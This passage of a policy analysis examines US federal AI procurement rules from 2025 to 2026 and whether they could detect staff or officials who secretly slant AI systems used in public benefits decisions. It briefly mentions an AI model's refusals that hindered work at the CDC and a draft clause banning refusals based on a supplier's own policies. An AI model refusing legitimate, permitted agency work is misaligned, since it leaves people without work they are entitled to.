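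Penalties give the contractor a reason to supervise its staff, but badly designed ones also give it a reason to hide what it finds. Take the manager who discovers the engineer's edit after launch. Let *F* be the penalty if the agency finds it first, *p* the chance that it will, and *R* the penalty if he reports it. If he cares only about money, he reports the edit when

*R* < *p* × *F*.

If a contractor faces a $1 million penalty for departing from the contract and a 10% chance of discovery, his expected penalty is $100,000, so he will report the departure only if doing so costs him less than that. He will keep quiet if the contract charges the full $1 million either way. A contract should therefore charge much less for departures that the contractor reports promptly. Better testing also helps, because with a 40% chance of discovery he will report whenever doing so costs him less than $400,000.

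### The 2025 order and the OMB memoranda

US federal rules now include versions of several of these terms. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, issued memorandum M-25-22 on buying AI. OMB told agencies to seek contracts that let them keep monitoring a system's performance, require notice before the vendor adds AI features, and avoid dependence on one supplier. These terms would be useful whatever the cause of a fault.

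President Trump's order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, required agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". The first requires a model to be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and the second requires it to be neutral and not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's answers unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

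That exception treats hidden and open choices differently, much as the definition of covert value imposition does. But the order's test is whether the user can find out about a choice, and the user of a government system may be a caseworker with no authority over policy. The order also covers only partisan or ideological judgments. An engineer who secretly trains a model to accept weak excuses for leaving a job has a policy preference, but lawyers could dispute whether it is ideological.

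OMB explained in December 2025, in memorandum M-26-04, how vendors should show that they comply. At a minimum, agencies must obtain the vendor's acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad answers. They can ask for more, such as information about training, system prompts and tests for bias, but OMB discourages them from demanding a model's weights. Because nearly all of this information comes from the vendor, it would help an agency find a limit that the vendor knows about and is willing to admit, but not a change that an employee made secretly.

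### The GSA clause in March and June

The General Services Administration (GSA) turned these duties into contract wording. The law firm Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) dates the first draft to 6 March 2026, two days after Anthropic received notice that it had been designated a supply chain risk. GSA gave suppliers two weeks to comment. It also bypassed the usual process for making regulations, as JD Supra's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) points out.

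The draft would have given the government a licence to use a supplier's AI for any lawful purpose. According to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026), the draft would also have barred systems from refusing a request because of the supplier's own discretionary policies. Every supplier would have faced roughly the demand that Anthropic had just rejected, and the same temptation to hide a limit rather than announce it.

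The March draft's one advantage for detecting hidden preferences was its broader scope. That draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" in general, which would probably have included models that score benefit claims for fraud. The second draft, which GSA announced on 17 June in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), covered only large language models. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), a trade group, welcomed the change. The narrower scope made the clause easier to apply but left out the systems whose thresholds and labels most directly decide who gets what.

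The June draft also dropped the ban on refusals, as the law firm Wiley noted in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) adds that GSA narrowed the licence, protected trade secrets from the documentation duty, and promised suppliers written notice and a chance to fix a problem before ending a contract for cause.

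The draft replaced the ban on refusals with the closest thing to a prohibition on covert value imposition in any of the three versions. A contractor "must not intentionally introduce or embed partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's output (quoted in Venable, 2026). The draft listed the ways someone might do this: the selection of training data, fine-tuning, system prompts, and the documents a system looks up before it answers. Given that list, a developer could hardly have claimed that a prompt was only a technical setting, but the agency would still have had to prove intent.

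### The October clause

GSA announced the final version on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*. GSA issued it in memorandum RGO-2026-01 as a class deviation, an instruction to its contracting staff to depart from the published regulations. An earlier edition of that memorandum, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), explains how such deviations work. Staff may use the new wording immediately, must use it in new solicitations from the effective date, and can choose whether to add it to existing contracts. A formal rule will follow, with public comment.

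*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that GSA had removed most of the "unbiased AI" wording, along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make their models prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when users ask for factual information or analysis, and indicate uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete.

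This lets an agency object to a slanted model without proving that anyone slanted it on purpose. But a company could make reasonable efforts, with careful training and a proper review process, and still employ someone who evades the review. It could then say that it had met the contract's terms. The duty also fits some government work poorly. A model that decides whether an applicant had a good reason to leave a job is applying a policy, and its decision may not count as an answer to a request for facts or analysis.

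The clause also requires contractors to report material changes within seven calendar days. As Will explains, the duty covers changes that materially increase bias, weaken the model's guardrails, or make its answers less accurate or truthful. The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, as Zava (2026) notes in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, a blog post for companies that buy AI. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any harm it found.

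The seven-day notice rule is useful when an ordinary update goes wrong, but the notice comes late. A model that assesses 500 letters a day can process 3,500 before the agency hears anything. The March draft had called for advance notice. The rule is harder to apply to a hidden change, because it is unclear when the contractor has identified it. The engineer who made the change knew from the first day, but her company may not find out for years. If only the company's knowledge counts, the seven days don't start until it does.

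The rules are somewhat better on replacement models. Zava reports that contractors must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new models side by side for at least 30 days before a major version change and 15 days before a minor one. This overlap would be of little use to an agency without a saved set of test letters, which it could run on both models in an afternoon.

The government may also run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. According to Zava, it can test the system as its staff use it, and contractors must make their best efforts to supply the necessary tools. Testing the system this way avoids the mistake of relying on results from a consumer app. The clause also requires records of model routing where the system keeps them, so a tester could see which model had answered. An agency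 that also wants to read the training examples should name them in the contract.

A contract term meant to protect government data could destroy evidence. Zava notes that when a contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete the government's data and custom work, including fine-tuned weights and backups, unless the agency directs otherwise in writing. If the food assistance agency discovered the engineer's slant a year later, the model that had judged the letters might no longer exist. Agencies should ask for a copy of any model that decided people's cases before they let the supplier delete it.

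Finally, the government can suspend use of a model "at any time". The June draft had allowed suspension only until the supplier dealt with the performance problem. A supplier that loses its contract for cause may also have to pay the cost of taking the system out of service, up to 25% of the value of the affected order. On a $400,000 order that is at most $100,000. A large AI company would barely notice that amount and would probably worry more about losing future government business.

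### Suppliers' objections

Robles (2026) reported in *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* that contractors thought the June draft was better than the first but still wanted changes. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to it, Will (2026) wrote in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. They disliked the "unbiased AI principles" and feared that the clause would shut out open-source models. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the entire clause.

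The objection about open models was partly practical. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called it unworkable to make prime contractors pass the clause's duties down to the developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Such a developer may have no contract with the company that uses its model, and no reason to sign one. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued more generally that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

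GSA largely accepted this. The duties now pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data. Prime contractors also do not have to apply the foreign-control rules to fully open models, whose developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. Models whose developers publish only the weights are not exempt.

Andrews's principle makes sense for privacy, because a company that never sees the government's data cannot leak it. It works less well for hidden values, because a developer could train a slant into an open-weight model and publish it without ever handling government data. Under the October clause, that developer may have no obligations to the agency. The prime contractor must use its best efforts to vet its AI subcontractors, but it may know no more about the model's training than the agency does. GSA's exemption for fully open models is easier to defend,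 since an auditor can read their training data.

PSC also asked for a phased timetable and lighter paperwork, and warned that compliance would be burdensome. GSA responded to complaints about burden mostly by narrowing the clause, which no longer applies when contractors use AI only internally. That limit is sensible for a company that uses a chatbot to draft its invoices, but it also seems to exempt a contractor that uses a language model to write the code for a benefits program and delivers only the finished program. Any departure the model introduced would reach the public, and the clause would not require anyone to look for it.

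### Who decides what is neutral

The objections to the neutrality wording were more about the government's power than the suppliers' costs. *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, who says the cuts reflect how unworkable the requirement was, "both technically and contractually". GSA could not drop the requirement completely because the 2025 order still binds federal agencies. Suppliers must still provide documents about the "unbiased AI principles" on request, although the clause no longer lists those principles.

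Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but worries about the phrase "unsolicited ideological content", since "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". She fears the government could use the phrase to reject whatever it has decided to call ideological. Her fear has some basis, because the only dogma the order names is one that the administration opposes. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the October version gives officials less opportunity to pressure suppliers than the drafts did, but still gives them some.

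A buyer could use the clause to covertly impose its own preferences. Suppose a procurement official thinks benefits are too generous. She writes 200 test questions about welfare, marks any answer that mentions hardship as "unsolicited ideological content", and keeps the questions secret. Two of the three models fail, and she suspends them. The agency head hears only that they failed a test for bias. The agency then uses the third model, which turns out to be the strictest of the three, to judge applicants' letters.

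If she wanted that result, this is covert value imposition, even though she wrote no code. She configured the system by choosing its model, she had no authority to change the policy, and she hid the change from the official who did. If the agency head had designed the test herself, the applicants would be no better off, but she would have been deceiving the legislature and the public about a policy she had the authority to set.

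Suppliers may also respond to a hidden preference before anyone enforces it. A company that loses a contract after its model discusses a certain subject will probably train the next version to avoid that subject, and its other customers may get the same model. Nobody would have ordered the change, so a court would have no order to review.

Agencies do need some secrecy, because a supplier that knows the exact test questions can train its model to pass them. Under the June draft, the government had to reveal its benchmarks only when it cited biased AI as the reason for acting against a supplier, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*. An official could have avoided revealing them by giving a different reason. A right to suspend "at any time" makes that easier, though federal agencies can already end most contracts for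 their own convenience.

A better arrangement would work like a public examination. The agency would publish the topics, the grading rules and some sample questions, and keep the other questions secret until after the test. It would give written reasons for any suspension, and someone outside the agency would check that the questions covered more than one side's complaints. People would still disagree about what neutrality means, but they could see which definition the agency had chosen.

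### European and British rules

European buyers can use model contract clauses for AI that cover more than language models. A community of public buyers published the clauses with the European Commission's support and updated them in March 2025. The clauses grew out of terms that the city of Amsterdam had developed. The full version is for systems that the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk, including many that help decide who gets public benefits. It deals with training data, documentation, logs, human oversight and the buyer's right to audit. A lighter version covers other systems.

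These clauses could cover a fraud model's label or threshold, which the October clause does not. But the Act's definition of AI leaves out programs that only follow rules written by people, so the clauses would not cover an ordinary benefits calculator unless the buyer chose to use the template anyway. The clauses are voluntary, and there is little evidence about how many agencies use them or how often those agencies carry out the audits they are entitled to.

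Britain relies more on publication. Under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a public body publishes a record that describes a tool, its purpose and its data, and identifies any outside supplier and who is responsible for the tool. The food assistance engineer's edit would not have appeared in such a record, but applicants and journalists could have compared the published rule with what the tool did, much as Civio used the Spanish ministry's documents to explain BOSCO's refusals.

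Britain's compliance is easier to check, and at first it was poor. The government announced in February 2024 that the standard would become mandatory for central departments. That November, *The Guardian* reported that no department had registered a system since the announcement. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in January 2025. Those figures are nearly two years old, but they suggest that agencies will not publish much just because a rule requires it. It is too early to judge whether suppliers comply with the October clause.

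### The documented cases under the October clause

The October clause would have prevented none of the six documented cases, mainly because it would not have applied to the conduct involved. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from Wiley, it covers purchases of chatbots, AI agents and similar products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It does not cover conventional software, or a state agency's own contracts unless the state copies the wording.

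The clause also does not govern software that an agency's own staff write. Sahil Lavingia worked for the government when he built his program for Veterans Affairs, and so did Justin Fox when he put grant descriptions into ChatGPT. At most, the clause could have bound the companies that supplied their models. Another OMB memorandum, M-25-21, covers AI that agencies build or buy, and requires tests and an impact assessment before they use it for high-impact decisions. A dishonest developer on an agency's staff could mislead the assessors as easily as one working for a contractor.

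The clause is most useful when a supplier's model has a fault that the supplier does not want to hide. Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) were probably a fault of this kind, so the table includes them. The table shows each case as if the clause had been in force at the time.

| Case | Would the clause have applied? | Likely result | What might have worked better |
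|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado benefits | No: a state system with conventional rules | Missed | A separate tester with cases drawn from the law |
| ICE detention tool | No: not a language model | Missed | A duty to publish the change, since the agency had ordered it |
| VA contracts | Not to Lavingia's program or prompts | Missed | A named official's approval of the prompts |
| Humanities grants | Not to Fox's question or his use of the answers | Missed | A duty to tell the decision-maker which reasons came from AI |
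| Grok, May 2025 | No: a consumer product | Missed, though in a government version xAI would have had to report the change | Two people's approval for every change to a prompt |
| Lottery numbers | No: state lotteries with conventional software | Missed | An independent check that the running program matched the reviewed code |
| CDC refusals | Yes, if the contract included it | Perhaps exposed sooner, if the CDC had used its right to test | A trial with the agency's own prompts before staff relied on the model |
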